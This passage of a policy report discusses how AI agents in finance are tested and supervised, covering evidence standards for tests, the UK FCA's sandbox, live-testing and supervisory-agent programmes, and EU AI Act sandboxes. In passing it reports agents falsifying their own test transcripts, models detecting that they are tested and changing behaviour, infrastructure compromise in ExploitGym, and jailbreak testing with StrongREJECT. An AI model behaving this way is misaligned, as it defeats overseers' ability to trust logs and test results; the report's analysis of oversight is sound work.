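The framework has fifteen dimensions on which to judge the evidence from a test. Isolation, logging and transfer are the most relevant here:

| | What to record | Why it mattered in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | A network diagram, firewall rules, who and what has access, the reach of every password or key, tests of the emergency stop, and proof that each control was on during the run | OpenAI had tested its sandbox but left its reasoning monitors off |
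| Logging | Actions, interventions and their times, the true state of the system, any gaps, and protection against later changes | Most of METR's transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and some contained falsified entries |
| Transfer | Matching results from the test and the real setting, the differences between the two, and the remaining uncertainty | The tests ran without the safeguards that ordinary users' models have |

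The factor in the last row can greatly change a result. OpenAI later measured how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. A rate from the stripped-down test would therefore badly overstate the risk from the product. Anyone running another stripped-down test would underestimate their own risk if they relied on the product's rate.

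Singh and colleagues grade each dimension as strong, moderate, weak or absent for a particular claim, and treat unclear evidence as absent. In one example, an agent completes tasks on imitation websites. The test may have excellent logs and be easy to repeat, but support for the claim that the agent is safe on real accounts is absent unless someone has shown that the permission controls would hold there. The test still supports the narrower claim that the agent completed those tasks with the tools it had.

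They recommend keeping logs that nobody can alter unnoticed and having different people run and review the test. The July transcripts suggest that the agent being tested should also have no access to the system that writes the logs.

### How far this applies to small simulations

Most simulations in finance hardly need containment. A scripted trader or a Q-learning program can choose only from the actions its programmer gave it, and the language models in ReguSim can only propose orders in a simulated market. Even if the simulator contacts a vendor's model over the internet, the model itself cannot open a connection. Requiring such projects to build defences like OpenAI's would waste money and discourage useful tests.

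This changes once the agent can run code, install software, browse the web or use a real account. A tester who gives an agent Robinhood's functions for both simulating and placing orders is relying on it to choose the right one. It is safer to remove the function that places orders and any working password, and to show before the trial starts that the agent cannot act outside the test.

A model can recognize that it is being tested without any outside connection. In ReguSim, for example, a model might notice a price beyond the daily limit, conclude that the market is artificial, and then follow the rules more or less carefully than it otherwise would. Testers can search the traders' stated reasoning for remarks that the market is artificial, and report rejection rates with and without the sessions that contain them. They can also remove impossible prices, which would improve the simulation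 anyway.

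## The UK Financial Conduct Authority's programmes for sandbox trials, live testing and AI supervision

In most experiments so far, researchers chose both the AI agents and the rules. At the UK Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), firms bring AI products they hope to sell, and most of the rules are already in force. The FCA lets firms develop early products on artificial data and helps others try more mature products on real customers. It is also building AI agents to use in its own supervisory work. These programmes roughly correspond to simulation, pilot and production oversight. None of them is devoted to shadow running, and firms don't have to take a product through them in order.

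### The Supercharged Sandbox

In *Supercharging the digital sandbox*, the FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu (2025), presented a partnership with the chip maker Nvidia to help firms experiment with AI. The Supercharged Sandbox is a sandbox in the software sense, a test environment, while the FCA's older Regulatory Sandbox is one in the legal sense.

The Supercharged Sandbox is for firms still exploring what an AI product could do. They get computing power, technical support and synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate real ones. A bank could, for example, try a fraud detector on invented payments without exposing real customers' data. NayaOne provides the platform, and Nvidia provides processors and software.

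The first cohort ran from October 2025 to January 2026, and the second began in July and was due to finish in December. The FCA received 199 applications for the second cohort, up from 132 for the first, and accepted 21 organisations. Their projects include fraud detection, tools for governing AI, and safer ways for AI agents to pay on a customer's behalf. Anthropic is giving participants access to its Claude models and coding tools.

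It isn't clear how realistic the tests are. According to PYMNTS's *FCA Boss Warns AI is Moving Faster Than The Law* (2026), the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, spoke in June 2026 of firms using "real-world data" in the sandbox, but the FCA's written description mentions only synthetic data. PYMNTS cites a warning from Mudit Gupta of the consultancy EY that synthetic data can reveal sensitive information and reproduce old biases in a less noticeable form. A fraud detector trained on synthetic data may also learn how the data were made instead of what fraud looks like, much as ReguSim's monitors relied on traders' names.

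The main published result is that firms say the FCA's AI Lab, which includes the sandbox, helped cut their development time from a year to three months. Rusu relayed this in an April 2026 FCA speech, *Supporting fintech in the next phase of innovation*. The time saved is useful to the firms, but it doesn't show whether the products became safer. The FCA doesn't appear to have published how many sandbox projects failed, or why.

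### Trying AI on real customers

The FCA proposed AI Live Testing in April 2025 and chose the first cohort that September. Its current *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference*, from January 2026, require a firm to have a working prototype of a product that matters to financial services and to plan to launch it within a few months. The firm must already have identified the product's AI-specific risks, done some testing, and worked out how to measure those risks in live use. It also needs any authorisation legally required for the activity. Internal uses such as marketing or human resources may not qualify.

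Seven firms joined the first cohort, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander, according to Mortgage Soup's *FCA begins live testing programme to guide safe use of AI in financial services*. Many of their products, such as tools for resolving debts or deciding how much to save, were for ordinary customers. Investment International's *FCA selects firms for second cohort to live test AI applications* lists eight firms in the second cohort, including Barclays, UBS and Experian. Some are testing AI agents that make payments, or software that detects money laundering.

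The FCA works on each test with Advai, a London company that specialises in evaluating AI. They first discuss the product with the firm testing it, covering its purpose, technical design, who oversees it and what could go wrong. They then assess whether the firm's planned tests, controls and monitoring address those risks. Finally, the firm runs the product in the live market, monitors it against the agreed measures and evaluates the findings with the FCA. A cohort takes about six months.

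The FCA may ask for monitoring information, but the terms don't give it a direct feed from the product or a separate log, so it depends heavily on what the firm records. This is reasonable for a product that only drafts letters, but for an agent that moves money, the FCA should also check the payment system's records.

Customer protections vary by product. Before the live phase, the FCA and the firm agree on safeguards and how the firm will deal with any harm. The FCA can end a firm's participation at any time, although it would presumably need its ordinary powers to take the product off the market. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* explains that firms also remain subject to the Consumer Duty, which requires them to avoid causing foreseeable harm. But the terms set no common limit on how many customers are exposed and no standard compensation. They also don't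 require a comparison group, so a firm may be unable to tell whether customers would have done better without the AI.

The terms are equally flexible about how much evidence is enough. A test lasts until there are sufficient data for a comprehensive view of the product's risks and benefits, and for rare harms that could take a long time. Suppose 300 customers use an AI debt adviser and none receives seriously harmful advice. If the true rate of such advice is $p$, the chance of this clean result is

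$$(1-p)^{300}$$

When $p$ is 1%, that chance is still about 5%. The test therefore can't confidently rule out a rate of 1%, at which a product with a million customers would harm 10,000 of them.

The FCA planned to publish an evaluation of AI Live Testing in late 2026 but now expects to publish it in the first quarter of 2027, according to its *FS25/5* page. Some early lessons may have gone into the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice published in October. The collection contains 20 short case studies and draws on ordinary supervision as well as the sandbox and live tests, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026).

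National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that some firms had introduced AI before deciding who was responsible for it, so staff had no clear way to raise problems. Others assumed, without checking, that customers would understand the AI's output. One firm tested its AI-assisted replies to complaints on customers before using them, and the customers found the new wording clearer. These lessons are sensible, but they can't replace an evaluation of how often the live-tested products harmed customers and whether they did better than similar products outside the programme.

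### No formal pass between the programmes

A firm that has used the sandbox can bring its test results, a list of known risks and a tested set of controls to AI Live Testing, which would help it meet the entry conditions. However, the FCA asks only for "some" testing before deployment. This testing doesn't have to take place in the sandbox, and the FCA doesn't set a score that the product must reach.

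Firms can also join live testing, which is for mature products, before the sandbox, which is for early experiments. Scottish Widows, a pensions and insurance company owned by Lloyds Banking Group, took part in both live-testing cohorts and then joined the sandbox's second cohort in July 2026. It may have brought a different product to the sandbox, because each place in live testing is for one use of AI.

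| | Supercharged Sandbox | AI Live Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Product on entry | An idea or early version | A working prototype close to launch |
| Data | Synthetic, according to the written terms | Real customers and markets |
| Main evidence produced | Development and early test results | Monitoring results in live use |
| Formal pass needed from the other programme | No | No |
| Certificate at the end | No | No |

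The FCA also states that AI Live Testing is not an audit or a check of regulatory compliance. It has good reason to be cautious, because a certificate could soon be out of date and a firm might use it to blame the regulator when something went wrong. But because the testing has no pass condition, a customer who hears that a bank tested its assistant "with the FCA" learns only that the bank took part.

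### Supervision by AI agents

The FCA is also changing how it supervises firms after testing ends. Its board commissioned Sheldon Mills to review AI in retail finance, and *The Mills Review* (2026) recommended an "agentic supervisory model". At present, firms assemble evidence and send reports, and supervisors read them and decide what to ask next. Under the model, AI agents would do more of this routine work and look for patterns across many firms.

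Mills describes the use of AI by the role left to the human. Applied to a supervisor at the FCA, the roles are:

| Human's role | What the AI would do |
|---|---|
| Operator or collaborator | Search, summarise, draft and check documents |
| Consultant | Link evidence across firms and suggest further questions |
| Approver | Prepare an information request or other action for a supervisor to authorise |
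| Observer | Act continuously within set limits while a supervisor watches the results |

He advises the FCA to go as far as the approver role but not the observer role. Human supervisors would remain responsible for judgements and for decisions to intervene.

The strongest reason for the model is that some problems are too small for any one firm to notice. Suppose 100 firms use the same language model for customer service, and each normally receives about 100 complaints a month. A faulty update then increases complaints by 5%. Counts of independent events typically vary by about their square root, so each firm's total would normally vary by about ten, and a firm would probably ignore a rise to 105. A regulator adding up all the complaints would see a rise from 10,000 to 10,500, which is about five times the normal variation of 100.

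In practice, complaints aren't fully independent. A newspaper article about bank charges could increase complaints at every firm in the same month, and the agent might wrongly blame the language model. The regulator would also need to know which firms use which model. Mills accepts that firms would have to supply more structured data, and that smaller firms may need simpler systems or more time. He also warns that closer monitoring could discourage reasonable risk-taking if the FCA sets its thresholds badly.

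### The first-responder agent

In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, a June 2026 speech, Rathi said the FCA was "exploring" an AI agent as a first responder for wholesale markets, where financial institutions trade with each other. The agent would help supervisors find market abuse sooner by using the billion rows of data the FCA receives each day.

By October, the plan was more specific. According to the National Law Review (2026), Rusu said in a speech that the agent would supervise around 9,000 small firms that report their wholesale transactions. The aim is to leave human supervisors more time for complex work. Small firms probably get little individual attention now, so even a fairly crude agent might find breaches nobody would otherwise have looked for.

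False alerts could still make the agent impractical. If it assessed each firm once a day and wrongly flagged 1% of the honest ones, it would produce about 90 false alerts every day. At two hours each, reviewing them would take 180 hours, or the full working day of about 24 people. Supervisors under that pressure might approve whatever the agent proposed without properly reviewing it, which would undermine the human check that Mills wants.

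The FCA is also building AI tools to oversee about 60,000 law and accounting firms, which will come under its anti-money-laundering supervision in 2028. It already regulates the conduct of roughly 35,500 firms, according to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up*. The new firms don't produce an order log like a stock exchange's, so the tools will presumably have to use records such as client checks and risk assessments, in which a breach is harder to define. Good results on market abuse would therefore be weak evidence of how well these tools will work.

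### What the FCA hasn't published

The FCA doesn't seem to have published any account of how it tested the first-responder agent or the anti-money-laundering tools. No public figures appear to exist for the share of breaches they catch or the number of false alerts they raise. It is unclear whether the FCA has shadow-run them. The FCA supplies synthetic data to firms, but it hasn't publicly described using such data to test its own agents.

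The closest known precedent is the FCA's 2024 Market Abuse Surveillance TechSprint. Firms and technologists there explored how AI could detect manipulation across several trading venues, according to A-Team Insight. An exercise like this can produce promising ideas, but it doesn't test the agent the FCA now plans to use.

The FCA has a legitimate reason to keep some details secret. If it published the agent's thresholds, manipulators could stay just below them. But it could publish overall error rates by type of firm, and describe the types of breach it planted in the test data, without revealing the thresholds. Mills argues that the FCA's own AI should meet the standards it expects of firms, and the FCA expects firms to stress-test their AI and plan for failure.

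Such a test seems feasible even for the law and accounting firms. The FCA could create synthetic firms with known faults, add them to anonymised records of real ones, and measure how many of the faults the agent finds. It could then run the agent in shadow mode before 2028 and have supervisors review a random sample of the firms it didn't flag. Without that sample, the FCA would learn about the agent's false alerts but not about the breaches it missed.

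### Testing products and testing rules

The sandbox and AI Live Testing examine firms' products under existing rules and test the rules themselves only indirectly. Suppose the FCA were considering a limit of £500 on any payment that an AI agent makes without asking the customer. A firm in the sandbox could show that its agent obeys the limit. But to find out whether £500 is a good limit, the FCA would have to run the same agents with limits of £100, £500 and £1,000, then compare the losses from fraud and mistakes with the number of legitimate payments that each limit interrupts.

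The programmes could easily provide the agents for such an experiment, but the FCA hasn't announced one. Instead, what it learns from the programmes affects its rules more slowly. During a live test, the FCA may give a firm individual guidance, or waive or modify a requirement. If several firms have the same problem, it may clarify the requirement for everyone. This can reveal that a rule is confusing or unnecessarily expensive, but is less likely to show that a rule is too weak, because a firm has little reason to complain about a requirement it can meet without effort.

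The FCA also holds short policy workshops called sprints. One brought together around 100 experts to discuss open finance, which lets customers share their data among financial companies. Rusu said in the FCA's *AI for growth* that the results would feed into "policy testing". The Paypers reports that the FCA plans another sprint on AI agents. Experts can point out a missing exception or a vague term, but they can't reliably predict how thousands of agents will respond to a limit.

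The one clear exception doesn't involve AI. The FCA's *What we’re learning from firms engaging with our innovation services* (2026) describes a group of companies in the older Regulatory Sandbox that plan to issue stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value against a currency such as the pound. The companies are testing how the FCA's proposed requirements could work in practice, and their evidence will inform the final policy.

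This tests rules before they take effect, and the FCA could do the same with rules for AI agents. It would need to allow for the participants' interests, since companies benefit from showing that a requirement they will have to follow is costly. Synthetic agents could help by letting the FCA simulate a dishonest issuer, or thousands of customers demanding their money at once, without waiting for a real company to volunteer.

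### How close the FCA should get to firms

Close cooperation lets the FCA learn about faults before a product reaches many customers. Firms in AI Live Testing have to share their findings openly, including details they would probably leave out of a routine report. In return, they learn how existing rules apply to their product. This is useful because the FCA has decided to rely on those rules instead of writing new ones for AI, and the firms that responded to the Mills Review mostly wanted clearer interpretation. Small companies also get access to computing and expertise that large banks can buy for themselves.

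The FCA's AI programmes create the conditions for regulatory capture, in which a regulator gradually comes to serve the industry it oversees. This can happen without corruption. If FCA staff approve a firm's monitoring plan and the product later harms customers, a strict investigation would also expose their own mistake. They may also find it awkward to penalise people they have worked with for months. There is no public evidence that capture has happened in these programmes.

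The FCA's interest in growth adds to the pressure. Applicants for live testing have to show that their product could contribute to the UK economy, and FCA officials often cite rising applications and faster development as signs of success. Firms will be less keen to apply if the regulator is known for punishing what it finds. To be useful, a programme has to attract participants and give them more than encouragement.

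The FCA reports that 92% of firms in its broader innovation services, which include the Regulatory Sandbox, were first-time users. This makes it less likely that a few large banks dominate its discussions with industry. However, newcomers still volunteer, and the FCA selects among them. Carelessly managed firms may never apply, so the FCA could easily form too favourable a view of the industry.

The sandbox also gives AI suppliers more influence. Mills warns that many firms' reliance on a few AI providers could create common points of failure. Yet the sandbox offers 21 organisations access to models from one of those providers, Anthropic, and some may build their products around those models. The FCA could reduce this risk by offering models from several companies and asking participants to show that their products still work after switching from one to another.

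Two developments could make the FCA's evidence less dependent on cooperative firms. Mills recommends that the FCA build its own capacity to assess AI models instead of relying only on what firms and vendors report. The FCA has also confirmed that its incident-reporting rules will cover serious AI failures and near misses, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Firms may underreport near misses, but the rules should at least cover some firms that would never volunteer for a test.

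The FCA could also separate the staff who help a firm design its test from those who investigate the firm later. The evaluation of AI Live Testing needs a similar separation, because the FCA is due to assess its own programme. The evaluation would be more convincing if outside reviewers could examine unsuccessful tests as well as successful ones, and if the FCA published how many firms withdrew, changed their product or decided not to launch it.

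## The EU AI Act's regulatory sandboxes and real-world tests

The European Union's AI Act gives supervised trials more legal weight than the FCA's live testing has. A company that tests an AI system in one of the Act's regulatory sandboxes receives an exit report, which the bodies that later check the system must count in the company's favour. A company that completes the FCA's live testing gets no certificate, and no other authority has to consider its results. The Act also sets separate rules for testing AI systems on real people outside a sandbox.

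The Act's strictest requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants and some AI in medical devices. Before selling such a system, a company must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets these requirements, which include risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Depending on the system, the company does this itself or pays an independent organisation called a notified body. Companies can choose to use a sandbox before this assessment.

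### Who runs the sandboxes

Article 57 requires every EU country to have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2027. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the deadline by a year. Countries can run a sandbox jointly or join an existing one that gives them equivalent coverage.

The Digital Omnibus also allows the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the largest AI models, to open a sandbox at EU level. This sandbox would mainly take systems built by the same company as the underlying general-purpose model, along with AI in very large online platforms and search engines. A start-up that built a hiring tool on another company's model would normally go to a national sandbox. In its 2025 proposal, the Commission expected the AI Office to set up the EU sandbox from 2028, but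 the final law makes this optional and sets no date.

Few countries were ready for the original deadline. In August 2025, only Spain had a sandbox running, five countries were setting one up and sixteen had announced no plans, according to a parliamentary count cited in Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026). Some of those five may have opened theirs since, but Spain's pilot ended in June 2026, according to Infobae's *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer 'sandbox' de inteligencia artificial* (2026). The number operating now is therefore uncertain and probably small.

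Spain's pilot received 44 applications and accepted 12 high-risk systems. It cost about €4.3 million, or roughly €360,000 per system, although the project also produced guides for other companies. A country that expects hundreds of applicants will need a cheaper method.

### The plan and the exit report

For example, a start-up that has built a tool for ranking job applicants would first agree a sandbox plan with the national authority, including safeguards and a time limit. If the trial involves real applicants, the plan must include a real-world testing plan. The authority then helps the start-up identify risks and advises it on how to meet the Act's requirements.

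At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what the start-up did, the results and what both sides learned. If the start-up asks, the authority also gives it written proof of the activities completed successfully. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, notified bodies and market surveillance authorities, which police products on sale, must take these documents "positively into account", with the aim of speeding up conformity assessment "to a reasonable extent".

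The exit report is therefore evidence, but the tool still has to pass its conformity assessment. If the sandbox tested it only on applications written in English, the report would be weak support for selling it in France. Article 57 also sets no minimum score for leaving the sandbox. A company may use its exit report to demonstrate compliance but doesn't have to. If its tool did badly, it could presumably leave the report out, though the authority that wrote it would still have a copy.

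### Fines, damages and the power to stop

The authority can't fine a participant under the AI Act if the participant keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. Protection under other laws is narrower. If the hiring tool breaks data protection law, the start-up avoids a fine only if the data protection authority was actively involved in supervising the tool and gave guidance on compliance. The Digital Omnibus requires sandboxes to involve data protection authorities when a system processes personal data, which should make this protection easier to get. (The sentence on fines mentions only "prospective providers", so a company that already sells an earlier version of its system may want legal advice before relying on it.)

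None of this protects the start-up from claims for damages. If the tool wrongly rejects an applicant during the trial and the applicant has a claim under national law, the start-up remains liable. This seems sensible, because a company can have the freedom to make honest mistakes and still compensate the people it harms.

When testing reveals a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the company must reduce it adequately. If the risk cannot be reduced effectively, the authority can suspend the testing or the company's participation, temporarily or permanently, and must inform the AI Office.

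### The common rules in Article 58

Article 58 requires the Commission to set common rules for all the sandboxes in an implementing act, a more detailed regulation made under the main law. The Commission published a draft in December 2025 and took comments until 13 January 2026, according to the European Commission's *Regulatory Sandboxes*. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) commented in March.

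The rules are now in place as Implementing Regulation 2026/2487, according to the Greek business site Newmoney. Applicants must show that their system is not yet on the market, or that it has changed enough to need a new assessment. Small companies and start-ups get free technical, procedural and regulatory support.

Article 58 of the AI Act required the Commission's implementing act to ensure that authorities decide on sandbox applications within three months, that they can extend projects, and that participation in one country's sandbox has the same legal effects throughout the EU. The act also had to give national authorities as much flexibility as possible in how they run their sandboxes, so these can still differ considerably between countries.

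National sandboxes already differ. Spain took its participants through training, analysis and adaptation of their systems, and a check of compliance with the Act. In Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur's *AI regulatory sandboxes* describes examining new and complex legal questions with companies, in physical, digital or mixed sandboxes. Two companies could therefore receive exit reports with the same legal standing, even though one report is based on a systematic check of the product and the other mainly on legal advice.

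### Reusing personal data under Article 59

Article 59 gives participants permission to do something that data protection law might otherwise prevent. They can reuse personal data that someone lawfully collected for another purpose to develop, train and test an AI system. The European Commission's *Article 59* lists the conditions. The system must serve a substantial public interest in one of five areas:

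- public safety and health
- the environment
- energy sustainability
- transport and critical infrastructure
- public administration and services

Finance and recruitment aren't on the list, so neither a credit-scoring model nor the hiring tool would normally qualify.

A project that qualifies must keep the data in an isolated environment, delete them at the end, and not use them to make decisions about the people concerned. It must also need the data to meet one of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems that it can't meet effectively with anonymised or synthetic data. A hospital developing a tool to detect a rare disease, for example, might first have to show that artificial patient records don't reproduce the disease well enough. Because the law makes real data the fallback, companies have a reason to measure how well results from synthetic data transfer to real data.

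### Real-world tests under Article 60

A company can also test a high-risk system on real people without joining a sandbox. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the law, shows how the Digital Omnibus widened this option. Article 60 originally covered only the high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, such as hiring. It now also covers AI in many products with their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. A new Article 60a lets countries create similar schemes for other products, and the Commission said the car industry was likely to benefit.

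| | In a sandbox | In a real-world test outside a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The authority accepts the company and agrees a plan | The authority approves a plan, and 30 days of silence usually counts as approval |
| Time limit | Depends on the project | Six months, plus up to six more |
| Fines under the AI Act | None if the company follows the plan and guidance in good faith | Article 60 gives no special protection |
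| Damage to others | The company is liable | The company is liable |
| If something goes wrong | The authority can suspend the test if nobody can reduce the risk effectively | After a serious incident, the company must act immediately or else suspend or end the test |
| At the end | The authority writes an exit report | The company tells the authority the final outcome |

A test counts as approved if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, unless national law excludes tacit approval. This is a weakness, because an understaffed authority could approve a test without reading the plan. A company can extend a test beyond six months just by notifying the authority in advance and explaining why it needs more time. However, the authority can demand information and inspect the test without warning.

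People must freely consent before the test begins. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions* specifies that the company must first tell them the nature and aims of the test and any inconvenience it may cause. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask the company to delete their data. Law enforcement tests are exempt from the consent requirement if asking for consent would make the test impossible, but the test must then have no negative effect on the people in it.

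Requiring consent protects applicants but makes the results less representative. Applicants who expect software to treat them unfairly may be the most likely to refuse, and the software may also handle their applications worst. A company should therefore report how many people refused and, where the law allows, how they differed from those who took part.

The company must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A hiring tool's decision is hard to reverse once the employer has given the job to someone else. One solution is shadow running, in which the tool ranks the applicants but recruiters decide without seeing the ranking.

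Six months may be too short for a small company to find a serious problem. Suppose the tool recommends 30% of men for interview but only 24% of equally qualified women. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference with the usual 5% significance test, the number of applicants needed from each group is roughly

$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{0.30 \times 0.70 + 0.24 \times 0.76}{(0.30-0.24)^2} \approx 856$$

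or about 1,700 in total. A start-up whose customers receive 100 consenting applicants a month would have only 600 after six months and 1,200 after a year. It could finish a lawful, well-run test without finding any bias, even though the bias was there.

### Software for testing inside a sandbox

The Act doesn't require sandboxes to run technical tests or specify which tests they should run. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) divides the sandbox process into 29 activities, from advice before participants apply to monitoring after they leave. It distinguishes sandboxes that give only legal and procedural guidance from those that add technical testing, for which an authority may have to bring in outside experts.

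In October 2026, a related team released open-source software for this technical work. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026) first sets out 11 requirements. Testers should be able to choose tests for each system, combine tools from different sources and add new ones. Each party should have its own view of the results, with limits on what it can see, and the software should write reports automatically. Results need a common format, a log that reveals tampering, and good security. The code should be open, and companies should be able to run it on their own computers so that sensitive data stay under their control.

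The common format is the only item on the list that comes solely from the Act. Open code and local operation come from consultations with authorities and European testing initiatives. Each of the other eight draws on two of three sources, which are the law, the consultations and the team's experience as testers. The list is therefore a reasonable design proposal, and a country could run a lawful sandbox without following it.

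To assemble a test, the Configurator first has the user fill in a questionnaire on the AI system's sector, risk category, users and the people it affects. A language model turns the answers into a standard profile. The user can correct this profile and sometimes needs to, because the model has put systems in the wrong sector and left out groups of affected people. Nobody has measured how often it makes these mistakes.

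A technical tester then chooses from a catalogue of currently ten tools. Some test language models for problems such as bias or unsafe answers, while others test conventional prediction software. The tester consults the company about the choice, and the authority can require a minimum set. The software then creates an environment for the chosen tests, runs them, converts their results to the common format and produces a report, which the authority can attach to its exit report.

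Buscemi and colleagues acknowledge a conflict of interest in the choice of tests. Without falsifying anything, a company can make its product look good by leaving out a test the product would fail. The report lists the selected tests so that the authority can check for gaps. The authority can find gaps only if it knows which tests should have been included, so a required minimum for each type of system would protect better.

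### What the pilot covered

The team tried part of the Configurator with EUSAIR, an EU-funded project that coordinates sandbox pilots. The product in the trial was an Italian start-up's AI assistant, which helps organisations write data protection impact assessments in English, French and Italian. EUSAIR played the authority's role.

| Part of the Configurator | Purpose | Used in the pilot? |
|---|---|---|
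| Questionnaire and profile | Describe the AI system and guide the choice of tests | No |
| Test engine | Run the tests under controlled access | No, the team ran them separately |
| Common data format | Make results from different tools comparable | Yes |
| Shared dashboard | Let technical, legal and business experts discuss the results | Yes |
| Report generator | Produce a report for the authority | Yes |
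| Tamper-evident log | Reveal later changes to the records | No |

One of the two tests was StrongREJECT, a collection of prompts designed to make a model give harmful answers, and the other measured how well the assistant completed assessments with various models and languages. The assistant failed what Buscemi and colleagues call a "non-trivial" proportion of the StrongREJECT attacks. Its developers added safeguards, and it did better when the team repeated the test. EUSAIR attached the resulting report to its exit report.

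This is a good example of a company fixing a fault before its product goes on sale. But the developers had seen the assistant's StrongREJECT results when they improved it, so the second score may overstate how well it would resist unfamiliar attacks. A better check would use attacks the developers hadn't seen and also count how many legitimate questions the new safeguards blocked.

The unused log is probably the most important gap. The log calculates a short code, called a hash, from all its entries. Changing an old entry changes the hash, so anyone with a copy of the original hash can detect the alteration. The pilot produced no log, so the authority would have had to trust the testers' records. Even a working log couldn't reveal that an entry was false when first written, which matters because OpenAI's agents tried to falsify their own transcripts.

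### Whether the lessons reach the rules

Under the Act, sandboxes should contribute to "regulatory learning", meaning that authorities should use the results to improve rules and guidance. The Commission and the European AI Board, which represents the member states, can read a company's exit report if the company agrees. Publishing the report requires the agreement of both the company and the national authority. Companies have a reason to keep unflattering reports private, so the available reports may give too favourable a picture.

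Annual reports should be more useful, because they have to cover incidents and lessons and, where relevant, recommend changes to the Act. Authorities must send them to the AI Office and the Board, and publish at least an abstract. But the first report is due a year after a sandbox opens, which means August 2028 for a sandbox that opens at the August 2027 deadline. The Commission then has to take the reports into account only "where appropriate", and it doesn't have to explain why it rejected a recommendation.

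The clearest result so far is a set of compliance guidelines that Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, published in December 2025. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026), Spain's early experience enabled AESIA to publish them. The guidelines could save other companies time, but they explain the existing requirements without changing them.

No binding rule or technical standard appears to have changed because of a sandbox. The Digital Omnibus changed many of the Act's rules in July 2026, but the reasons given in its introduction are mainly late standards, slow national preparations and higher compliance costs than expected. The introduction doesn't cite a failed sandbox test as the reason for any particular change to the high-risk requirements. Spain's pilot may have influenced officials informally, but outsiders can't check that. Authorities could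 make future influence visible by publishing each recommendation with the test that prompted it and the Commission's response.

*Testbed Europe* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) argues that the Act creates a space for constant experimentation, which makes the law less stable. This instability may become a problem once many sandboxes produce recommendations. So far, though, lawmakers have changed the Act faster than the sandboxes have produced evidence about it.

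The Commission might also help regulators learn more by having several companies try different versions of a requirement. In the hiring example, recruiters could review every rejection in one group and a random tenth in another. The authority could then weigh the mistakes caught in each group against the time spent. Article 57 doesn't require such comparisons, so an AI Act sandbox, like the FCA's programmes, mainly tests a product against existing rules.

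### How much freedom a sandbox gives

The FCA's original 2016 sandbox offered companies temporary relief from some requirements. Article 57 of the AI Act contains no general power to waive the Act's requirements, although *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* suggests that sandboxes under the Act may also grant temporary exemptions, for example from documentation or logging duties. The article directs authorities to use their existing discretion to support innovation, "within the limits of the relevant law". A company hoping for looser rules may therefore decide that a sandbox offers little more than advice, and go straight to conformity assessment.

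A company needs fewer exemptions before its product goes on sale, since most of the Act's product requirements apply only from then on. During the trial, it is protected from fines, so it can ask about a possible breach without fear of punishment, and Article 59 lets some public-interest projects use data they otherwise couldn't. For a start-up without its own lawyers, the advice alone may be very useful. The benefit is much smaller for a large company that already knows how to comply, especially as an exit report is meant to save only a "reasonable" amount of time later.

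Other sandboxes may get more freedom. On 4 December 2026, EU countries agreed on a recommendation on regulatory sandboxes for new products of all kinds. According to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, it allows temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements and encourages joint guidance on evaluating sandboxes. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the Commission's original proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. However, the recommendation isn't binding and can't add to the AI Act a power to waive requirements.

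### Whether companies will choose the easiest country

The European Parliamentary Research Service warns that some national authorities may have more resources than others, and that companies might choose less demanding sandboxes. The common rules are meant to prevent this by giving every sandbox similar procedures and legal effects. But they could also make the problem worse, because a company has more reason to choose a lenient country if an exit report from there counts for as much as one from a strict country.

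The advantage is limited because the product still has to meet the same requirements afterwards, the company remains liable for damage, and a market surveillance authority can investigate the product whatever its exit report contains. A company may also prefer a demanding sandbox, because a thorough test finds faults while they are still cheap to fix and may impress customers. Its choice probably depends on whether it wants to improve its product or mainly wants a document to show.

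So few sandboxes have operated that hardly any evidence exists yet. Once more are open, the AI Office could give several of them the same AI system with known faults and compare the exit reports. If one authority missed faults that the others found, it would need more staff or better tests. The AI Office could also publish how many applicants each sandbox receives from abroad, and check whether the sandboxes that miss the most faults attract the most foreign companies.

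## What each stage should establish before the next begins

Many of the experiments tested a rule or a control, which the FCA's programmes and the AI Act's sandboxes did not, but most of those experiments ran only in simulation. The table shows what each case tested and whether anyone could check the results against real markets or customers.

| Case | What it tested | On whom | Who ran it | Check against reality |
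|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq's one-cent tick | A rule | Synthetic investors and dealers | BiosGroup, with Nasdaq | Yes. Five of six predictions came true, by the builder's own count |
| US five-cent tick | A rule | Real traders in 1,200 stocks | The SEC and the exchanges | Yes. The pilot ran in the real market |
| Tokyo's smaller ticks | A rule | 1,000 synthetic traders | Mizuta and colleagues | Partly. The direction was right but the size wasn't |
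| Spoofing experiments | Detectors | Scripted and learning traders | Byrd; Wang and Wellman | No |
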